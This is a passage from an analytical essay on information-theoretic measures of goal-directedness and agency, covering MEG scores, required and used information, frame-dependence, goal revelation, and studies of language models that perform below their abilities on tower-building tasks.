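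They also made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and four, using an optimal policy each time. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. The overall drop makes sense, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the goal was unknown, the scores barely changed, at 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4 nats. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the wider goal, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better. The search for an unknown goal can also miss the best candidate. With the one-square goal it found a score of 34.3 nats, although the true reward would have given 37.8.

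### Systems that do the opposite

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits for the goal of getting it. This follows from the result about units, which still holds when the utility is multiplied by a negative number. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that it measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

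The symmetry is only partial when there are more than two actions. Suppose one of four boxes holds food, and a system always opens the box after the one with the food. It never eats, but the goal of avoiding food does not predict which of the three empty boxes it will open, so it scores 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits for a system that always eats.

MacDermott and colleagues also suggest, but do not use, a correction that multiplies the score by the sign of E_π[U] − E_random[U]. This makes the score negative for any system that does worse than random, so the mouse that avoids the cheese scores −0.28 bits. The corrected score is surely better for deciding whether a system pursues a particular goal. The correction is less necessary when the goal is unknown, because avoiding cheese is then one of the goals under consideration.

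But a system can do the opposite of what it is trying to do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The correction would turn its positive score into a negative one, although the thermostat itself is the same. Levine also notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. The mouse that avoids the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese and misread the smell.

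### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG confuses being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. In one of their cases, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so pursuing it looks the same as wandering. Their example of a stone that craves cheese raises the same problem. In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

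Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the definition is too permissive, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that the system cannot affect. MEG handles this well by giving all such systems a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, so strictly speaking all behaviours there are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but it only means that nothing the mouse does there can be evidence for the goal.

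They think the black hole may be an exception to the result about goals a system cannot affect, because the mouse influences which way it moves. But the proof still works, because it needs only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true if all that matters is ending up in the hole. If the goal also specifies which side the mouse falls in from, the score can be positive, which raises the separate problem of how finely to specify a goal.

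The maze without cheese is more troubling because a hungry mouse that searches every corner gets the same score for wanting cheese as a mouse that isn't interested. An observer could tell them apart by testing both in many mazes, some with cheese, but the score would then depend on which mazes the observer included. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within a single environment. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them to different places. They suggest that observing behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment might help.

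### Performance compared with ability

Neither an agent that pursues a goal incompetently nor one that could reach it but doesn't try will do well on MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow. Let R be the reward it earns, R_random the reward from random actions, and R_able the reward it would earn if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure is

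GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random]).

In the two-box world, a system with a poor nose that finds the food 80% of the time scores 1 if that is the best its nose allows. A system with a perfect nose and the same success rate scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest this approach might help with cases like the stone. But a stone can do no better than random behaviour, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

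Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, the models had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but measurements had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors in this test to simulate the towers each model could have built if it had measured just as carefully in the tower task.

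Most models performed below their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

In another task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of their actions were replaced by random ones. No model did this perfectly, but the same two models got very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when it only had to build, but it did no better than other models on the whole task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they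 were still well short of what it could have built.

These results depend on the models trying harder on the short tests than on the long tasks. If a model also makes little effort on the tests, they underestimate its abilities, which makes its score too high. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead looks at whether language models act on their own preferences, and reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models.

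The measure is useful for detecting a lack of effort, but it cannot rank a bird above a bacterium when each makes full use of its abilities, because both then score 1.

### Acting on a mistaken map

A system may also do badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied how OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal square in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, but a useless key distracted it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves in those grids were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

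They then trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activations. It identified around 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

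This fits the intentional stance, which predicts actions from beliefs and desires together, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would match the reconstructed map by chance. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves, about 87% on average, than the reconstructed map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed map matched more moves than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier. In preliminary tests, they altered the activations to move the agent or the goal on the model's map. This changed the model's moves only when they altered all layers at once, so they have not yet established that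 the map guides its actions.

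## The view that every grade depends on an observer's choices

MacDermott and colleagues can score behaviour for an unknown goal only after an observer has picked the target variables. The other grades also depend on an observer, who must specify a goal and a level of success for required information, a viability function for semantic information, and a default for optimization power. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that no measure can remove this dependence, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that somebody has to make independently of the system.

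### Four prior commitments

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from a standard definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and steers what happens to it in light of those goals. The paper argues that an observer must make a choice before checking any of these four conditions.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary of an artificial learner can also be drawn in different places. An observer could include a program's random number generator and whole neural network in the agent, or only the network's last few layers, and the best policy for the agent can change with that choice.

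A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own action, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. A causal model can make this difference precise, but the analyst has to choose the variables, and sometimes the model reveals an agent under one reasonable choice but not under another.

An observer can too easily find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees fits the goal of doing so. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour. An observer who wants to exclude such goals needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

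How adaptive a system is depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A working thermostat seems to adapt because it switches the heating on in the cold and off in the warm, but it follows a single rule that never changes. Used information includes any dependence of the action on the state, even under a fixed rule, so choosing it as the measure means counting the thermostat as adaptive.

This is a good argument that every verdict on agency depends on prior choices. It gives weaker support to the paper's further claim that those choices are arbitrary. For the source of action, for example, the paper claims only that two plausible choices sometimes lead to different verdicts, and one of those choices might still be better. It also matters how much a verdict changes when the choice changes, which can be calculated for the bit count.

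### One walk worth one bit or three

Suppose eight cells lie in a row and a lamp lights up above one of them, each with equal chance. A system walks to the lit cell and stops. The information it needs to be certain of success depends on its goal, even though the walk is the same. It needs 1 bit if the goal is to reach the correct half of the row, 2 bits for the correct pair of cells, 3 bits for the correct cell, and none for stopping anywhere in the row.

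Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity. They describe a goal as a list of propositions that are true when the system reaches it, and ask how to tell a system pursuing that goal from one pursuing the same goal with one more proposition added. In the row of cells, each added proposition halves the number of acceptable places and so requires another bit. The list has no natural end. For example, if the lamp is equally likely to hang over the left or the right part of its cell, and the system always stops directly beneath it, we can count a fourth bit.

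Adding a proposition to a goal can never lower the information required at a given success rate, because any policy that achieves the stricter goal also achieves the looser one at least as often. It doesn't always raise the requirement, since reaching the cell at a walking pace takes no more information than just reaching it. Observers who disagree about how fine the goal is can therefore agree that a finer version never requires less information. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) describes the same relation in terms of behaviour: the more finely a system distinguishes states in order to act differently in them, the more information it has to process.

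The minimum also covers the system's own policy, so the information required for what the system achieves cannot exceed the information it uses. If the observer records only the eight cells, the walker uses 3 bits, and no choice of goal can raise its score above 3, though a range of 0 to 3 is still large for a grade.

The range would do less harm if a finer goal raised the scores of all systems together. It does not. For eight equally likely cells and a success rate q of at least one in eight, the required information is

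3 − H(q) − (1 − q) log₂ 7.

The table compares two imperfect walkers, using the success rate that each achieves at each goal.

| Walker | Goal: correct half | Goal: correct cell |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops in the correct half, at random within it | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Stops at the lit cell 60% of the time, otherwise in the wrong half | 0.03 bits | 0.91 bits |

Whoever picks the goal decides which of these walkers ranks higher.

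### Goals that lead to the same behaviour

An obvious answer is to watch the system and find out which goal it has. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how much an observer can learn this way. They treat the goal as a random variable G, whose probabilities express the observer's beliefs beforehand. Goal revelation is the mutual information between G and the path of states that follows.

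They group goals into classes. Two goals belong to the same class Z if they would make the system behave identically in every situation it could reach. The path depends on the goal only through behaviour, so it carries exactly as much information about the goal as about the class:

I(G; path) = I(Z; path) ≤ H(Z).

If a hundred equally likely goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which goal the system has by watching it. The goals have an entropy of 6.64 bits, so at least 5.64 bits of uncertainty remain, however long the observer watches.

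The walker in the row is an extreme case. Suppose it would walk straight to the lamp whether it wanted the correct half, the correct pair or the correct cell. All three goals are then in one class, so an observer can't tell which one the walker has by watching it, and still has to choose a grade of 1, 2 or 3 bits.

Repeated observation helps only with an extra assumption. If we assume that a system aiming for the correct half would stop at random within it, the system would hit the lit cell three times in a row only once in 64 attempts, so three hits would be good evidence for the finer goal. MEG uses an assumption of this kind when it picks the most random of the policies that perform equally well. But a system aiming for the correct half might walk towards the light just because that is easiest.

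An experiment can reveal more about a system's goal than observation alone. If someone blocks the lit cell, a system that wants the correct half will presumably settle next to it, while a system that wants the cell will try to get in. The obstacle creates situations the system could not reach before, so goals that were in the same class may now lead to different behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* allows for this when it says that behaviour leaves the goal open "without intervention". Each experiment rules out some goals, but no finite number of experiments rules out every finer description somebody could invent.

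Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with five possible goals and eight actions. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. On average, seeing the outcome removed 0.50 bits. Of the rest, 1.69 bits remained because different behaviours could have the same outcome, and 0.14 bits because different goals led to the same behaviour. Shared behaviour was the smaller obstacle here, but each of the five goals was a distinct outcome. Goals such as "this cheese", "any cheese" and "an end to hunger" would overlap much more.

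The observer also has to know which behaviour belongs to which goal. In one of their examples, a person has two possible goals, and a device delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the device's connections, the person never gets what they want, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. An observer who does not know about the swap will confidently infer the wrong goal whenever the device delivers anything.

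Looking inside a system might reveal its goal without depending on an observer's choices, but Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Their conclusion seems too strong, because this failure shows only that the difference is hard to find in raw weights. The weights determine what a network does, so someone could run it on a few examples of each task and see which one it performs.

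Their more interesting point is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. As long as everything yellow in its maze is cheese, finding cheese and finding something yellow require the same information, and no examination of the mouse will show which goal it has. If a lemon is added to the maze, the two goals can get different scores.

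### Changes of description that cost nothing

Observers also choose how to describe the world, even when they agree about the goal. Required information is fairly robust here. Suppose an observer splits each state s by recording a further variable W, such as the weather, that makes no difference to the reward. Then

I(S,W;A) = I(S;A) + I(W;A|S) ≥ I(S;A).

Any policy that reacts to the weather can be averaged over the weather within each state s. The new policy takes each action in s as often as the original did, so it earns the same reward, but the last term on the right-hand side of the first line is now zero. So reacting to the weather can only add bits, and the minimum does not change.

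Used information, unlike required information, can depend on what the observer chooses to record. Suppose a bird always opens the correct one of two boxes, using its beak in rain and its foot in dry weather, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely. The bird uses 1 bit if the observer records only the food and the boxes, and 2 bits if the observer also records the weather and the body part. The required information is 1 bit in both cases.

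Economists who study attention call this property invariance under compression. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) makes it the key axiom of the model that uses Shannon's theory to measure the cost of attention. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that it holds for a wider family of information measures, not just Shannon's.

The bit count ignores how alike two states look. This makes it independent of the observer's labels, but it also leaves out something that makes a goal hard for an actual animal. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) illustrates this with a bet. A screen shows 100 red and blue balls, with 40, 49, 51 or 60 red, all equally likely. Accepting the bet wins a prize if most balls are blue and loses the same amount if most are red. Only the majority affects the payoff, so the policy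 that needs the least information for a given accuracy errs as often with 49 red balls as with 40. In experiments by Dean and Neligh, however, people recognised larger majorities more easily.

Duplicating an action is harmless too. If a box has two handles that work equally well, a policy that chooses between them according to the state uses extra bits and gains nothing. The policy that uses the fewest bits can treat the two handles as one action. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay likewise report that people treat duplicate options as a single option when gathering information takes effort. The multinomial logit, a common formula for predicting choices, counts duplicates as separate options.

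MEG uses that formula to predict single decisions, so duplicate actions affect its score. If the left box has one handle and the right box has 99, and each handle counts as an action, a system that always gets the food scores about 3.3 bits instead of 1, although the required information is still 1 bit. Most of that score comes from the rounds with food on the left, where the random baseline predicts the correct action only once in a hundred tries.

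Archer and colleagues compare several measures of the information used in long tasks and find that they differ mainly in how they assume an uninformed system would behave. Suppose the goal is always to the north or east, and an agent tosses a coin between these two directions at every step. If the measure assumes that an uninformed system moves in all four directions equally often, it gives the agent 1 bit per step, even though the agent ignores where it is. The result is zero if the measure instead uses the agent's own average behaviour as the baseline.

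### Changes of description that do cost something

Required information does depend on what the observer counts as an action. Archer and colleagues treat an agent that keeps to a compass bearing as taking in no information about its state, because it chooses "north" everywhere. Suppose instead that its actions are to go forwards, backwards, left or right, and that it may start each step facing any of the four compass directions. Going north then takes 2 bits of information per step. A walker with a compass still has to read it, and in the first description that reading is part of the action.

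An observer who leaves relevant variables out of the state can miss all the information a system uses. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) points out that an action can be independent of each of two variables and still depend on the two together. For example, suppose one coin toss decides whether the food is in the red or the blue box, and another decides which box is on the left. Given the result of only one toss, a system that always finds the food is equally likely to open the left or the right box. An observer who records only one toss therefore measures 0 bits of used information, while an observer who records both measures 1 bit. Including irrelevant variables does not cause this problem.

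The observer also chooses the time step, and for a system without memory the total depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a coin toss places a lamp on the left or right side of a fish tank for an hour, and a fish without memory keeps to the lit side. Each time it decides where to swim, it has to look at the lamp again. If the observer counts one decision a minute, the fish needs 60 bits in the hour, but if the observer counts one a second, it needs 3,600 bits for the same swim. The figure per decision stays at 1 bit, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the time between decisions. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, measure controllers without memory this way, by the average information per step between the latest observation and the action.

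*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses directed information, which counts only what each action reveals beyond the earlier ones:

Σ I(S₁,…,Sₜ ; Aₜ | A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁), summed over the time steps t.

The fish's first action reveals where the lamp is, and its later actions add no more information, so the total is 1 bit however short the steps are.

The time step still has some effect when the lamp moves. Suppose the lamp changes sides at random, once an hour on average, and the fish follows without delay. The directed information is then about 7.3 bits per hour with one-minute steps and 13.3 bits per hour with one-second steps, because shorter steps record the time of each change more precisely. If the fish took a variable time to react, its movements would no longer show exactly when the lamp changed sides, and the figure would level off as the steps got shorter.

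Transfer entropy, which observed semantic information is based on, also excludes information that the system's own past already provides. For the systems in *Response and flux of information in extended non-equilibrium dynamics* (2021), the transfer rate hardly depends on the time step once the step is short enough. *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (2016) recommends always distinguishing this rate from the total over an interval. Anyone who compares a bacterium with a bird should therefore state whether they are using the rate or the total, and over what period.

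The observer also chooses whether to count information read from memory. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, count it along with what a controller reads from its senses, because carrying information forward also uses a limited resource. By this count, a fish that remembers the lamp's position is back to using 1 bit at every step. Counting memory is reasonable for an engineer who has to build it, but it makes the measure depend on the time step again.

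### Where the system ends

The system with the poor nose shows how much the score depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the nose is part of the system, the state of the world is the position of the food, and the system's 80% success rate requires 0.28 bits. If the observer instead puts the nose outside the system, the state of the world is the nose's signal. The signal is correct 80% of the time, and the system always follows it. Any other policy would do worse, so the same 80% success rate now requires a full bit about the signal. Moving the boundary more than triples the score without changing anything in the room.

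Other agents raise a similar difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in a maze that can smell the cheese and observe each other's decisions. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The reward for an action therefore depends on what the observer assumes about the rival. For example, suppose two boxes each hold a portion of food and the rival empties one first. The second mouse needs no information if the rival always opens the left box, because it can always open the right one, but it needs 1 bit to eat every time if the rival chooses by tossing a coin.

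Samengo gives the most radical example, in which the goal disappears altogether. In Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from nineteenth-century physics, a gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole, and a tiny demon controls a door over the hole. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. Someone who watches only the gas sees it reach the same final state from almost any starting point, as if shrinking were its goal.

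The demon has to detect each molecule before it moves the door, and Samengo assumes that it never erases its memory. With 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the uncertainty about which side they are on falls from 100 bits to zero. The demon's memory now holds a record of where they started. Samengo shows that entropy falls only if the observer leaves the demon out of the system. The entropy of the gas and demon together stays constant. Since she identifies goal-directed behaviour with a fall in entropy, the larger system has no goal.

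The bit count depends on the choice of boundary in much the same way. If the demon is the system, its movements of the door carry a lot of information about the gas. But the used information is zero if the system is the whole sealed container, because there are no surroundings for it to carry information about.

Samengo concludes that observers create agents by drawing boundaries, though she thinks the world also plays a part. In her example, if the demon doesn't compress the gas on weekends, a person who believes that the gas wants to shrink will make bad predictions on those days. That person will do better by distinguishing weekdays from weekends, and better still by including the demon. Observers can draw any boundary, but some boundaries lead to worse predictions than others. The gas would also stay spread out if moved to a container without a demon, while the demon could presumably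 compress a different gas.

### Choosing the frame by maximisation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measures depend on the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution, which they call subjective choices of the scientist. To make these choices more objective, they suggest selecting the ones that give the highest semantic information. For a fixed boundary and timescale, for example, a scientist can search for the starting distribution with the highest value of information. This distribution describes the conditions in which the system benefits most from knowing its surroundings. Searching over boundaries and timescales too might detect agents automatically.

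The idea works well for the timescale of the food-caching bird. The bird's knowledge of its caches hardly matters over an hour, matters over a year, and makes no difference over a century, because the bird will be dead by then. It matters most somewhere in between, which is also where a biologist would look.

The search over boundaries is more troublesome. Suppose we treat two birds on different continents, whose lives do not affect each other, as a single system. Because the entropies of independent systems add up, the pair's value of information is the sum of the two birds' values. A search for the highest value would therefore select the pair over either bird, and would go on adding birds. Dividing by size might help, but an observer would have to choose how to measure size.

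Searching over starting distributions can also make stones count as agents. One possible distribution puts all the limestone pebbles in dry fields and all the granite pebbles in acidic streams. Scrambling this arrangement moves half of the limestone into the streams, where it slowly dissolves. The pebbles' value of information is therefore positive over a long enough period, although it would be almost zero for an ordinary distribution of rocks. Maximisation selects for this kind of favourable correlation. Observed semantic information should avoid this result, as with the snow patches.

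Even if the search succeeds, the scientist still has to pick the viability function and the measure to maximise. The value of information and the amount of semantic information can give different results, as they do for the creature that flees its food.

### Stating the frame and translating between frames

A more modest reply is to report the observer's choices along with the score. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a choice of what to observe, over what period and under what policy, and compares systems only when these choices match. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) sets a similar requirement for empowerment, a measure of how many different future states an agent can reliably bring about. Suppose an agent can move to any centimetre of a track. An observer who records its position to the nearest centimetre counts a hundred times as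 many positions as one who records it to the nearest metre, and so gives the agent about 6.6 bits more empowerment. A comparison between two agents is therefore fair only if their positions are recorded at the same resolution.

Once the frame is stated, the result is not subjective. Reaching the correct one of eight equally likely cells every time takes 3 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, do not object to scores used this way. They regard a score as a fact about the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it, and they ask researchers to state the framework's assumptions prominently and apply it only where it is suitable.

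This keeps individual scores from being misleading, but it does not produce a ranking. The order of the two imperfect walkers reverses when the goal changes, and stating the goal does not settle which goal to use. For very different systems, it may be impossible to match the frames. A bacterium and a bird do not share a goal, and it is unclear what it would mean to describe a chemical gradient and a forest in equal detail.

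Defenders of measurement can also point to velocity, which depends on the observer's frame of reference but is not subjective. A passenger walking forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to someone seated in the carriage and 31 relative to someone on the platform. Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert one figure into the other, and both observers agree on the difference in velocity between any two passengers.

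The comparison shows that dependence on a frame does not make a quantity unreal. But physics has a precise definition of a frame and a rule for changing from one to another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* has neither, and leaves both the mathematics and the principles for choosing a frame to later work. The bit count has rules for a few changes, such as splitting states that the reward treats alike, but no rule can convert a score for one goal into a score for another using the score alone. For example, a system that always stops at the lit cell and one that stops anywhere in the lit half both score 1 bit for the goal of reaching the correct half. For the goal of reaching the correct cell, the first scores 3 bits and the second scores 0.08 bits.

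Translation is possible with a record of how often each state occurred and how often the system took each action in it. Anyone can use this record to calculate the success rate for any goal that concerns those states and actions, and then the information that rate requires. Researchers who disagree about goals could at least share the record. It would still depend on where they drew the boundary and which variables they recorded, and it would not show what the system does in situations it never met, such as a lit cell that someone has blocked.

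## Does the number describe the agent or its task?

Two observers who agree on the goal, the boundary and the variables to record will calculate the same required information, but they may still disagree about what it measures. The definition has no term for any particular system, and van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, call the result "a fundamental invariant of a task and the environment". If the number describes only those two things, a grade based on it ranks tasks rather than the systems that perform them.

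### One rule, several scores

A system that always opens the box with the food needs 1 bit of information when there are two boxes and the food is equally likely to be in either. If the food is in the left box nine times in ten, the system needs only 0.47 bits, the entropy of the food's position. With eight equally likely boxes it needs 3 bits, and if the food never moves it needs none. The system follows the same rule in every case, which is to open the box that smells of food. Changing the odds from even to nine in ten therefore roughly halves the system's score, even though the system is the same.

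The score of the system with the poor nose changes even more. When the food is equally likely to be in either box, the system's 80% success rate requires 0.28 bits. If the food is in the left box 90% of the time, the system still succeeds 80% of the time, but a blind system that always opens the left box succeeds 90% of the time. An 80% success rate therefore requires no information, so the system scores zero, the same as a stone.

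The best defence of the number is that a fact about a task can also be evidence about whoever succeeds at it. The height of a bar is a property of the bar, but anyone who has cleared it can jump at least that high. Similarly, a high figure sets a high minimum on the information a successful system uses. A low figure is much less informative, because good jumpers clear low bars too. The figure may also be low because the system's success depends on something other than sensing.

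### Success with few bits or none

Assembly robots need each part to arrive facing the right way. The obvious method is to look at the part and turn it, which takes 2 bits of information if the part is equally likely to lie in any of four orientations. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason instead dropped a flat object into a tray and tilted the tray, so that the object slid into walls, along them and into corners. Some tilts reduce the number of orientations the object could be in, and for some objects a sequence of tilts leaves only one. The robot carries out the same sequence every time, so it removes the uncertainty without using any information about the starting orientation.

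The sequence of tilts contains knowledge, since Erdmann and Mason's planner works it out from a simple model of how objects slide. Used information doesn't count fixed knowledge of this kind. Sometimes this knowledge is unnecessary. *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation* reports simulations and robot experiments in which a long enough series of random actions, chosen without any model of the object, also brought the object to a predictable final position.

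Roboticists treat this kind of minimum as a fact about the task. Tray-tilting was an early example of minimalism, "the art of doing X without Y". According to *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (2018), minimalism is meant to reveal the structure of tasks as well as save resources.

The tray can reasonably be seen as a tool of the engineers, who are the ones with a goal, but an agent's own body can also reduce the information it needs. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, calculated how much difference this makes. An agent on a grid of 11 by 11 cells moves north, east, south or west until it reaches the top right corner. The shortest route takes 10.1 steps on average and requires only 0.166 bits per step. As in van Dijk's grid, the agent can usually toss a coin between the two useful directions,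 here north and east. It needs a full bit only in the 20 cells along the top and right-hand walls, where only one of the two makes progress. A blind agent that tosses the coin everywhere still arrives after about 14.5 steps.

Polani then shuffled the four actions separately in each cell and kept the new arrangement fixed. The action that leads north in one cell might lead west in the next. The shortest routes are as long as before, and someone watching would see no difference in the agent's strategy. But the agent now needs more than 1.1 bits per step. In most cells, two of the four actions still make progress, but which two varies from cell to cell, so picking one of them takes about 1 bit. A blind agent now takes more than 220 steps.

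The goal, the grid and the visible behaviour are the same in both cases. If required information measured goal-directedness, the agent with the more awkward body would be more than six times as goal-directed as the other. The number therefore describes the task facing an agent with a particular body.

Learning can reduce the need for sensing too. *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) describes an agent that navigates despite unreliable senses because it has learned the right actions "by heart". Its movements have little mutual information with its sensors, but its fitness is high. Adami also reports an experiment by Edlund and colleagues in which simulated creatures evolved for 50,000 generations in a maze that required memory. Across 64 runs, a measure of how far the creature's whole network processes information jointly had a rank correlation of 0.94 with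 success, and was a better guide to it than the information passing between sensors and motors.

Used information misses only some of what an agent has learned. If a bird remembers where it hid this year's seeds, its movements depend on where the seeds are, even when it searches in the dark, so the count includes its memory. Its knowledge that seeds rot in wet ground adds nothing to the count, like the technician's knowledge of which repair fixes which fault.

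### What the best rule reveals about the world

Fixed knowledge of this kind can also be measured in bits. Suppose a machine is either running or stopped, and has a red button and a blue one. An onlooker doesn't know what the buttons do in either state and considers all possibilities equally likely. An operator who does know wants the machine to run as much as possible. The operator could follow one of four fixed rules, such as "red when it is stopped, blue when it is running". By symmetry, each rule is best for a quarter of all possible machines. Learning which rule is best therefore gives the onlooker 2 bits of information about what the buttons do.

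*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves the general result that, in a world with n states and m actions, the best deterministic policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world's dynamics. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

The proof compares worlds in pairs. For any two policies, it swaps the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ. One policy then does exactly as well in the new world as the other did in the old one. If all worlds are equally likely beforehand, each of the mⁿ policies must therefore be the best one in an equal share of them. (Ties between policies have a total probability of zero.) Learning which policy is best narrows down the possible worlds by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of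 information. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state, whether one adds up the rewards over a limited time, discounts later ones or takes a long-run average.

These bits describe how the world works rather than its current state. Suppose it is always best to press the red button. The operator then never has to look at the machine, so the used information is zero, but the rule still carries 2 bits about the buttons. The measure is therefore a good way to count the information in a habit, if the onlooker knows the habit is the best possible one. An onlooker who does not know this learns nothing about the buttons from the rule alone.

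The theorem's bit count is even less suitable than required information as a measure of goal-directedness, because it depends only on the numbers of states and actions. A saboteur who wants the machine to stand still also gets 2 bits, as does an operator who only slightly prefers that it run. In a world with 1,000 states and four actions, every optimal system gets 2,000 bits, whatever its goal. If an observer also records whether it is raining, the numbers of states and bits both double, because the theorem then includes worlds in which rain changes what the actions do.

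The theorem covers only policies that are exactly optimal, have no memory and observe the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave other policies, including nearly optimal ones, to later work. The theorem therefore cannot yet be used to compare a good system with a better one.

### When fewer bits are better

Sometimes a system needs less information because it is better organised. A person who always hangs their keys on the same hook needs no information to find them. Someone who leaves them in one of eight equally likely places needs 3 bits. It would be odd to call the second person more goal-directed.

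Van Dijk and Polani included this kind of foresight in their calculations. The usual method fixes in advance how often each state occurs, but agents partly determine which states they end up in. Just as an animal can save energy by crossing a river at a ford, it can save attention by taking a well-trodden path instead of going through dense forest. For each state s, they define the look-ahead information L(s) as the information used in the present decision plus all the information the agent can expect to use later:

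L(s) = H(A) − H(A|S=s) + E[L(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. An agent that keeps this total low may accept one demanding decision now in order to avoid many later.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) goes further and measures intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. If two systems do the same work, the one that processes half as much information scores twice as high. This measure concerns intelligence rather than goal-directedness, and irreversibly processed information rather than used information. Still, if using information takes resources, it isn't obvious that a system that pursues goals better should use more information.

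More information does not always help, even when getting it takes no resources. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, modelled a creature that follows a wandering food source around a ring. At each step the source moves one place clockwise or one place anticlockwise, with probability x each, and otherwise stays where it is. They mostly considered x between ¼ and ⅓. The creature can jump to any place on the ring, where it learns its exact distance from the source but not the direction.

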